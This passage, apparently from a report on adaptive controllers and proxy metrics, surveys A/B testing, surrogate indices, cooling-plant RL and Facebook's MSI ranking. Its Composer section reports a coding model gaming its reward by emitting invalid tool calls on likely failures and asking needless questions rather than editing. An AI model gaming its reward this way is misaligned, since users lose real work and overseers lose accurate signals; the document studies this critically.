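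Over four driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2 per cent without the shield to 0.7 per cent with it. The method was compared only with an unshielded policy, although the main argument for it is that it improves on shields with fixed thresholds. In the tables for the merging task without the shield, the collision rates in three of the four traffic conditions (0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254) have the same leading digits as the minimum distances to other cars (12.31, 19.92 and 25.41). This is very unlikely to be chance and points to a mistake in compiling the results. Tomashevskiy supplies code for regenerating them, but until somebody does so, the 92 per cent reduction deserves little weight. The paper lists the simulated setting, short training and small number of seeds as limitations.

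### Choosing between retraining, rollback and handoff

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents a supervisor that chooses how an image classifier should respond to *drift*, a change in the incoming images or in the right answers. Each response has a set cost: 0 units for doing nothing, 0.2 for recalibrating the classifier's confidence, 1 for a small adaptation to recent images, 1.5 for rollback to a validated version and 12 for retraining. The supervisor can also request correct labels at 0.05 each, or hand cases over to a fallback such as a human reviewer for 0.3. Rate limits on the heaviest interventions make it wait 400 steps between rollbacks and 800 steps between retrainings.

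The decision rests on a *risk certificate*. The supervisor draws a random sample of n recent cases, obtains the correct labels after a delay, and computes

U = error rate in the sample + √(ln(π²n²/6δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. (The supervisor divides an overall δ of 0.05 between the time steps, so the δ for any one step is smaller.) If U is at most 0.20, the classifier continues and the supervisor considers only the cheap measures. If U is higher, the supervisor hands cases over at once and schedules a rollback, or retraining if a rollback is not yet allowed.

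Lamaakal and colleagues compared this with five alternatives on three streams of images. The results below are for one stream, which showed tissue samples from a series of hospitals with different equipment. A violation is a time step at which the classifier's true error rate on the cases it decided itself exceeded 20 per cent.

| Method | Cost | Violations | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
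| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Hand over uncertain cases only | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Supervisor without certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Supervisor with certificate | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because both supervisors use the same monitoring signals and can take the same actions. The supervisor that used measured drift alone had seven violations, while the one with the certificate had none, at about a third more cost. On the other two streams, the certificate cut violations from 11 to 1 and from 8 to 0. Constant adaptation also kept violations low, but it intervened in about 80 per cent of the steps at which the classifier was already safe, compared with about 10 per cent for the certified supervisor. Increasing the label delay from 50 to 100 steps weakened the certificate only slightly. The certified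 supervisor then had one violation and took 78 steps to recover.

The largest sample in the listed settings is 64 labels per step. Even with δ at the full 0.05, the formula's second term is then about 0.30, so U would exceed the 0.20 threshold even if every sampled answer were correct. Getting below the threshold takes at least 173 labels with no errors. Taken literally, the settings would keep the system in permanent handoff, so the experiments presumably pooled labels over several steps or used a tighter bound.

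Handoff also makes the violation count look better, because cases that the system hands off no longer count towards its error rate. The results table does not give the share of cases handed off. The costs of 0.3 for a handoff and 12 for retraining are assumptions, and a hospital short of pathologists might set them much closer together.

Unlike the proxies in the earlier experiments, the certificate is based on correct labels, so it measures the goal itself, though late and from a small sample. The same kind of supervisor for the office building would have needed a technician to measure the humidity in a few randomly chosen storerooms each week, since sampling the electricity meter more carefully would not have been enough.

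## Randomised trials on live platforms: short-term metrics against long-term outcomes

A company with a live platform can compare two versions of its system on real users, rather than simulated ones, by assigning people to the versions at random. The industry calls this an A/B test. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they get, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. If the company records both the metric and the goal for each group, it can see whether a change raises the metric but lowers the goal.

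Most tests end too early to show long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. In an earlier survey of 13 organisations, most tests lasted two weeks or less, but these companies check the outcomes they care about every quarter or year. Workshop participants estimated that a change in content ranking takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches about 28 per cent of that size after two weeks. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, detecting the effect at that point takes about 13 times as many users as detecting it at full size.

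### A bug that raised Bing's revenue

The best-known case of a metric improving in a live test while the product got worse came from a bug. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which the bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, because people who had not found what they wanted searched again and the advertisements looked more relevant next to bad results. Bing's executives were using query share and revenue per search to guide their decisions. A controller that adjusted the ranking each week to raise queries and revenue would have learned to make the results worse.

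Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting the number of queries into factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a spell of searching that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. In a test, the experimenter sets the number of users in each group. If the search engine improves, sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should usually fall, because a good search engine answers a question in fewer attempts. In an invented example, a user makes 10 sessions of 2 queries each, or 20 queries a month. If bad results change this to 9.8 sessions of 2.25 queries, the total rises by 10 per cent to about 22, even though the user comes back slightly less often and has to do more work in each session.

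Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. Queries per session is harder to use, since it can also fall when people give up. Running a test for longer improves the precision of most metrics, but for sessions per user the precision hardly improved over a month, because the differences between users grew faster than the average did. The remedy is to include more users per day, but a platform running thousands of tests may not have enough to spare.

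Some of the damage outlasted the test. After another bug gave users a very bad experience, Kohavi and colleagues kept tracking the same people. A rollback had restored the software at once, but three months later the users' behaviour had still not returned to its earlier level.

A metric can also improve with no change in what users do. In one Bing test, extra code slowed the page slightly when a user clicked a result, and recorded clicks went up. Many browsers cancel the message that logs a click as soon as the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. A controller rewarded for recorded clicks could learn to slow the site down.

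### How Google measured what users learn

Showing more ads usually earns a platform more today, which gives it a constant incentive to favour short-term revenue over long-term results. Google's search advertising group wanted to know whether people who see many ads, or poor ones, learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this effect "ads blindness". They use "ads sightedness" for the opposite effect, in which good ads make people more willing to click.

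Running an ordinary A/B test for longer does not isolate the effect of what users have learned. The group shown more ads differs from the other group both in what it sees today and in what it has learned over previous months. The first difference is larger, and it changes with the season and with every other update to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to remove this difference by modelling, so they changed the design of the experiment.

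Their first design adds a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same ads after the test ends. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people learned during the test. This works, but the result comes only at the end, often after several months.

The second design measures users' learning every day. Google identifies users by cookies, small files stored in the browser, and gives one group the new treatment throughout. A second group also gets the new treatment, but Google draws it afresh each day from a large pool of users who otherwise see the ordinary ads. On day 60 both groups see the same kind of page, but the first has 60 days' experience of it and the second has almost none. If, say, the second group clicks on 10 per cent of pages and the first on 9 per cent, the difference of one percentage point is the effect of what the first group has learned.

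In ten such comparisons, users' willingness to click moved gradually up or down to a new level, depending on the quality of the ads, and an exponential curve fitted the change reasonably well. In 2011 Google changed the ranking in its ad auction to put more weight on users' satisfaction after a click. On smartphones, where the learning was strong, it reduced the number of ads by about 50 per cent over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. A short test would have made the cut look like a mistake. To use invented figures again, if extra ads raise clicks by 10 per cent at first but later make people 12 per cent less willing to click, total clicks end about 3 per cent lower than they began.

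This is a company's account of its own success, and the summary gives no revenue figures. The design leaves out advertisers, who may also respond to a change. Its logic is still sound and applies to any system whose users learn. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) studied the same question in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, for a feed where revenue and engagement often conflict.

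### Twenty-one months of advertising on Pandora

Pandora, an internet radio service, ran a trial long enough to show the effect of advertising levelling off. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, first circulated in 2018) covers almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1 per cent of listeners, got three, four or six interruptions an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per interruption. A control group of 10 per cent kept the usual arrangement. Pandora could not always find an advertiser to fill a slot, and it varied the ads only in its mobile apps, so the heaviest group actually heard about 5.0 ads an hour and the lightest about 2.7.

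In the final month, each extra ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.08 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.23. The group that heard the most ads listened almost 3 per cent less than the control group, and the group that heard the fewest listened nearly 2 per cent more. About 18 per cent of the lost time came from people listening for less time on the days they tuned in. The rest came in roughly equal parts from people tuning in on fewer days and from people not listening at all that month, so a metric that counted only minutes per visit would have missed most of the loss.

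The effect took 12 to 15 months to stabilise. At the start, 1 per cent more advertising cut listening by about 0.02 per cent; by the end, it cut listening by 0.07 per cent. A test of a month or two could have underestimated the loss by a factor of three. In a later trial of more than seven million Pandora users, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening also took over a year to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months. The time needed to measure an effect therefore depends on the outcome, even for the same change on the same platform.

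The Pandora trial is strong evidence that short tests can understate harm. It is weaker evidence that they get the direction wrong, because listening fell from the beginning. The trial also does not show that extra ads reduced revenue. One more ad per hour increased the usual load by about 28 per cent, so even with 2 per cent less listening, the number of ads heard would rise by about 25 per cent. More listeners also paid for the version without ads. An owner who cares about revenue and one who cares about listeners could therefore draw opposite conclusions. Under their agreement with Pandora, Goli and colleagues do not discuss what the company should do.

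Reiley (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*, registered the trial two years after it ended, so the registration cannot rule out that the outcome was chosen after seeing the data. This is a minor worry because the sample was so large and the losses in hours and days were similar. Goli and colleagues also analysed the same platform's records without using the random assignment. The standard statistical methods gave biased answers, and some had the wrong sign, suggesting that more ads would reduce subscriptions. This is a more useful warning, because many adaptive controllers learn from records of this kind.

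### Changes of sign, and groups that never get the update

Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report on named content quality as one area where early and late effects tend to have opposite signs. Facebook gave one group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more posts displayed. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but was above the comparison group's after three months. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher a year later.

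A controller with a two-week horizon would have made the wrong choice in all three cases. It would have dropped the quality terms, restored the trashy videos and kept sending the notifications.

Each of these trials tested one change, but an adaptive controller makes a new change every day, and nobody can run a two-year trial on each. The usual way to measure the combined effect of many changes is to keep a long-term *holdback group*, a small random set of users who do not receive them. Collis reports in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that Facebook's testing platform keeps such a group to measure the cumulative effect of its experiments, and that researchers used it as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

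A company whose controller retrains daily could keep 1 per cent of users on the last approved version and compare their retention with everyone else's each quarter. That would show whether the adaptation as a whole had served the goal, which a two-week test of today's version against yesterday's can't do. It would not show which update caused any harm. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem because the treatment keeps changing during the trial, and they add that a learning algorithm changes with its data even when no engineer touches it. Keeping the groups' data separate can also make the test unlike the real system. The comparison would also miss harm that reaches both groups, for example when a feed's rewards change what people post.

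### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

A company's goal of retaining users may differ from what users want from a feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter users got what they wanted by asking them. Twitter's ranking predicted which posts a user would reply to, share or linger over. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order.

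This was an audit in which each person judged both feeds, not a trial in which people used one feed or the other. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses. Compared with the chronological feed, the posts the ranking chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 each). They left readers feeling slightly worse about their political opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

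Participants said they wanted the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), but among political posts they preferred the chronological ones (0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. So for political content, the metric conflicted with what users said they wanted.

Stated preference also has faults as a target. Milli and colleagues re-sorted the roughly 20 posts per person by what that person said they wanted. The re-sorted feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Because the pool was so small and half of it was picked for engagement, this is a limited test of what such a ranking could do with all the posts on a platform.

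The audit measured reactions to single posts at one moment, so it doesn't show that engagement ranking makes people more hostile over time. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the feed for up to three months had no significant effect on polarisation. They also point out that the long-term effect on content could be larger than the one they measured, because writers may learn to produce what the ranking rewards, and such posts would then fill the chronological feed too. Neither their audit nor an experiment that changes the feed for a small share of users can measure that effect.

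### How often short tests get it right

Most of the workshop's participants did not think changes of sign were common, and they suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because it makes a better story. Good evidence supports their view. Kohavi and colleagues, who reported the Bing bug, found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect became a significant effect in the opposite direction as users got used to a feature. At Pinterest, a change to the app's notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent in the long run. Stalinski reports a field experiment on social media in which removing ad targeting sharply reduced both ad clicks, the short-term metric, and long-run engagement.

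In the largest comparison, from Netflix, the decision to launch at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 per cent of cases across 200 tests. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a precision of 79 per cent from the same study, meaning that about one in five of the changes that looked worth launching after 14 days no longer did after 63. Both figures can be correct because the 95 per cent also includes cases where neither result supported a launch.

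These results justify a good deal of confidence in short tests of ordinary product changes, but less in an adaptive controller that uses an easily measured metric. The two-month "long term" is short compared with Pandora's 12 to 15 months. The measures that predicted well at Netflix were also largely early readings of the long-term metric itself, which Sigerson and colleagues call an *autosurrogate* and describe as often hard to beat. Early visits may forecast later visits well even where clicks do not.

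The tests also cover only changes that somebody thought worth proposing. No engineer would suggest degrading Bing's results to sell more ads, so few deliberate tests include such changes, and their effects were discovered through a bug. A controller that searches for anything that raises its metric may also try such changes. A/B results also looked favourable before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, and releasing an update in stages has the same problem if each stage lasts only days.

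### The surrogate index

If no single early measure is good enough, a company can combine several. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome from a set of early ones. Call the early measures S, the users' characteristics before the test X, and the long-term outcome Y. From older data in which Y is known, the analyst estimates

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

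the average long-term outcome for users with those values. In a new test, the analyst calculates μ for every user as soon as S is available. The average in the treatment group minus the average in the control group is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose a streaming service finds that the chance of a member staying six months is 0.40 + 0.03D + 0.10C, where D is the number of days on which the member opens the app in the first fortnight and C is the share of programmes finished. If D is 6 and C is 0.6, the predicted chance (the index) is 0.64. A new design raises D to 6.5 and lowers C to 0.55, which raises the index to 0.65, so the service expects to keep one more member in every hundred. It can make this estimate after a fortnight, five and a half months before it can count who stayed.

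*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. The new test must be properly randomised. *Surrogacy* requires that, once S and X are known, knowing which version a user got adds nothing to the prediction of Y. *Comparability* requires that the relation between S and Y be the same in the new test as in the old data. Surrogacy is hard to satisfy for a permanent change, which goes on affecting users after the early measures have been taken. The old data are also confounded, because people with more free time use an app more this week and remain users for longer, whatever the app does.

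An index can nevertheless work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, the effect estimated from the index was indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to compare targeting by the index with targeting by the true outcome.

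The index can become misleading once it is used as a target. Suppose the streaming service lets a controller choose its reminders to maximise the index. Daily reminders could raise D from 6 to 9, and the index would then predict nine more members in a hundred. In the old data, somebody who opened the app on nine days was keen on the programmes, but somebody who does so now may be dismissing a notification. Comparability fails because nine days of use no longer indicate the same interest. Surrogacy also fails, because the reminders annoy people in a way that neither D nor C records. A workshop participant gave a similar example, in which a team finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 and starts sending notifications every seven days.

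Refitting the index helps, but slowly. If the outcome takes six months to observe and the controller updates daily, the newest complete data describe a system about 180 updates old. Keeping the controller close to the versions that produced the data limits the damage and also keeps the index closer to the conditions in which it was checked. Confidence intervals around an index are often much narrower than those around the real outcome, but they do not show whether the assumptions behind the index still hold.

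### Testing whether a proxy is reliable

A direct way to check a proxy is to see whether early effects on it predicted long-term effects across many past experiments. The shared noise found in the Google study of 554 experiments complicates this check. Suppose a test changes nothing, but one group contains more enthusiasts by chance. That group's early activity and retention will both be higher, so over many such tests the two will be correlated even though no change had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the proxy's effect in one with the long-term effect in the other. The true effect is the same in both halves, but the chance variation is independent. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) instead argues that the correlated error is itself informative about how proxies rank.

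Other recent work judges proxies by the decisions they lead to. Sigerson and colleagues describe a method that Netflix published in 2025, which tests whole decision rules on past experiments held out for the purpose and asks which rule would have done most for the long-term metric. Amudala's PROXIMA gives each proxy a score,

R = 0.6C + 0.2D + 0.2(1 − F),

where C is the correlation between early and late effects, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, D is the share of experiments in which the two have the same sign, and F is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves against the overall long-term effect. The last term is the novel one. It could catch a change that looks good on average while misleading the company about a particular group.

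Amudala reports 98.4 per cent agreement between the best proxies' decisions and those based on the long-term outcome, over 80 simulated tests built from two public datasets. That figure is almost no evidence of how good the proxies are. The long-term outcome favoured launching in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests, and the best proxies favoured launching every time, so a rule that launched everything would have scored the same. The 50 advertising tests are also random slices of one trial with the same treatment, so the correlation across them reflects mostly shared noise. Ranking the proxies by correlation alone gave the same winner.

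A convincing test of a proxy needs long experiments, including some in which the long-term outcome got worse and some in which it improved, and companies have few of these. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams stop obviously bad changes early and keep long trials for the most important changes, so platforms know more about how their proxies behave when a change helps than when it harms.

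## Records of systems that learn while in use

A system that learns while in use finds its own changes, whereas A/B tests try changes that engineers have proposed. Outsiders know about these self-made changes mainly from developers' reports and leaked documents. The fullest public records cover a coding assistant that its developer retrains several times a day, the cooling plants of data centres and large buildings, and Facebook's news feed.

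### A reward for staying silent

Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which provides plenty of data. The account is the developer's own and is unaudited.

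In its simplest form, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. This threshold reflects somebody's judgement of how annoying a bad suggestion is, in this case that one accepted suggestion exactly makes up for three rejected ones.

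Jain gives these numbers as an illustration. The actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Without accounting for size, the model could score well by offering trivial suggestions. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95 per cent of the time would earn 0.70 on average, while ten useful lines with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance would earn 0.15.

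The training method raises the probability of whatever earned a high reward, and its estimates are valid only for data from the version being trained. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the number of requests was the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. With an initial acceptance rate of 30 per cent, for example, rejections would fall from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

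Fewer interruptions are a benefit. But Cursor's stated goal is to make developers far more productive, and acceptance measures only what a programmer thinks of a suggestion within a few seconds. An accepted suggestion that contains a bug receives the same reward as a correct one.

### Composer's two ways of avoiding a bad score

Cursor's other system, Composer, carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues from March 2026, describes an update cycle of about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the updated model and releases it if the results show no significant decline.

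The short cycle means that the training data comes from a version close to the one being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Short cycles also allow up to 144 updates in 30 days. The tests are meant to catch a version that is worse than the one before. If each version is compared only with the previous one, a decline of 0.1 per cent per update, too small for any single test to detect, would add up to about 13 per cent in a month.

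In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits by the retrained model stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no sample size, duration or margin of error. The drop in dissatisfied messages is also hard to interpret, because users may complain less when responses are faster.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the instructions it uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to write one on tasks it was likely to fail. If, to use invented values, success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a task with a 30 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call avoids the penalty. Training makes failed attempts less likely,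 and because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, responses that are never penalised can become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company found it.

The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask some questions, since requests are often ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

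In both cases the model had learned to avoid being scored. Tab's designers deliberately allowed this by setting the reward to zero when Tab makes no suggestion. That does no harm in Tab, because the programmer carries on typing, but a Composer user who has asked for a change gets an error or another question instead.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, since any step between the user's reaction and the reward may be flawed. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

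The clarifying questions are awkward evidence for this, because users' reactions were already the source of the reward, and the reward favoured the behaviour. Staff exposed it through the editing rate, which they were tracking separately. Monitoring can also expose such behaviour without live users. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for the model's predecessor, and used monitoring tools to find and diagnose the resulting reward hacking.

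The argument holds for harms that users notice quickly. A programmer whose assistant has stopped editing code will notice the same day and can complain or switch to another product, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But if a security hole comes to light only after 90 days, Cursor could have released 432 more versions by then, and until someone finds the hole, the faulty edit counts as one that persisted. The same goes for code that works today but nobody can maintain next year.

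Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but the two failures occurred because the reward did not capture what users want. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks, with users judging a complete result every few hours instead of single edits. Each judgement would then be more informative, though the model would get fewer of them. The metric would also cover a longer period, but it would still miss faults that take months to appear.

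### Cooling plants, 2016 to 2022

Learned cooling controllers have an older and more reassuring record. In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, and DeepMind announced that it had cut the cooling bill by 40 per cent. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this too much work and asked whether Google could get similar savings without that work.

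The 2018 version acts by itself. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use. It rejects actions that it rates as low-confidence or that break the operators' safety rules. It sends the best remaining actions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own rules. Operators can return to conventional control at any time. Google also confined the system to a narrower range of operating conditions than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. This restriction is similar to a distance limit, but it applies to the state of the plant instead of the controller's settings.

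Gasparik and colleagues report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better after nine months. Comparison with a historical baseline does not rule out other causes, such as different weather or computing load, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from learning.

The trials by Luo and colleagues used a better comparison. The learned controller and the existing rule-based one ran the same plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists savings of 9 per cent at a university's chiller plant and 13 per cent at a mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it a demanding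 baseline. However, the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather with heavy loads, when the machines run near capacity and leave little to optimise.

The facility managers' requirements became 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. A controller can always obey a limit on its own commands, but it can only predict a reading. Ten neural networks each predicted the highest value that a reading would reach in the next 15 minutes, and the controller kept an action only if

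μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the standard deviation between the networks and u is the limit. With a limit of 45 °F on the water temperature, an action with an average of 44.2 and a deviation of 0.5 passes. With a deviation of 1, it fails. Because the networks tend to disagree most about actions unlike those in their data, the rule discourages the controller from moving far from what it has tried.

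The learned controller had to try new actions. The old controller's logs held about ten times as much data as the learned controller had generated, but they recorded nearly the same choices throughout, and models trained on them did not capture the effect of actions at all. Control theorists call this a lack of persistent excitation. In 5 per cent of decisions, about 14 a day, the learned controller therefore picked a promising but uncertain action from those that met the limits. To capture the effect of the water pumps, which use a lot of power, the team trained only on data the learned controller had generated.

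Before releasing a retrained model, the engineers checked its predictions against a few dozen known relationships. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. (A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts.) The combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to release a model. If the controller broke a limit by more than the tolerance or found no permitted action, the old rules took over automatically. Staff could also switch the controller off, and it could resume only after an operator flipped a switch.

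The limits needed a lot of revision. The facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was unacceptable, but nobody had asked them to list every such situation in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others prohibited things that the old controller did routinely, and the team relaxed them.

One of the controller's learned behaviors also shows how a limit depends on its sensor. Some chillers' own thermometers read 2 °F higher than the main one. The controller learned to set these chillers to 47 °F so that the main thermometer read 45 °F, exactly the limit. This was right as long as the main thermometer was accurate. If the main thermometer had been reading 2 °F too low, the water would have been too warm even though every log showed compliance.

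### Why cooling suited learning

The physics of a chiller plant is known well enough for engineers to write limits and tests before the controller starts, and the cooling load does not change to exploit the controller. Energy use is close to what the owner wants to reduce, and limits block the main ways of saving energy that would harm tenants. A cap on the water temperature, for example, also helps limit humidity, which the fictional office building's energy metric ignored. Most of the relevant effects appear within 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues used a hand-written rule for the number of running chillers, a decision that has to hold for two hours.

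The published results concern energy and the listed limits, not slow damage. Three months is too short to reveal extra wear on a compressor.

Reports since then have been more cautious than the early announcements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the work of Luo and colleagues as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the public evidence does not rule out predictive control, in which software plans ahead with a model of the plant. The boundary between the two is blurred, and *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) also describes its controller for a data-centre server floor as reinforcement learning. For safety, the label matters less than whether the software keeps refitting its model and acting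 on the result. The more recent hotel controller of Ali and colleagues had run only in shadow mode.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen ties between people and improve their well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, report that the company was also responding, less publicly, to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Staff feared users might eventually leave.

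The feed differs from Composer in that people set the weights and revised them after looking at test results. The adaptation law therefore ran partly through meetings and memos. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business article on documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed, the weights at launch were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
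| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words. Facebook could then multiply a post's total by a factor for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Suppose a holiday photo gets 100 likes and three significant comments from friends, all counted in full. It scores 100 + 90, or 190. A post that gets 20 likes, 40 angry faces and 30 significant, furious comments from strangers scores 0.3 × (20 + 200 + 900), or 336.

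Facebook set these weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about who responded to them than about the type of response. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore reflected both what users found meaningful and what kept them posting.

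The metric improved, and according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, MSI brought more interactions, daily users and revenue during 2018. Over the same period, evidence of harm built up inside the company. Hagey and Horwitz report that in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive material was spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. According to a November memo, links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and domains got more clicks when their posts had more negative comments. Company researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

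The people who supplied the posts also adapted. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The change also had benefits. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But Hagey and Horwitz write that the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed these benefits.

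Data scientists proposed several fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the system expected long chains of people to share or comment on. Facebook did this for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after early tests had reduced the spread of false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But she wrote in her memo on the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Zuckerberg thus served as a human check on the system, but he judged a repair to the MSI metric partly by its effect on that metric.

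Facebook had already cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5 when it announced internally, in September 2020, that the weight would go to zero around 1 October. The announcement came almost two years after the memo on negative comments. A planning document from July 2020 shows that staff had compared weights of 0 and 0.5 partly by asking which would be easier to defend in public.

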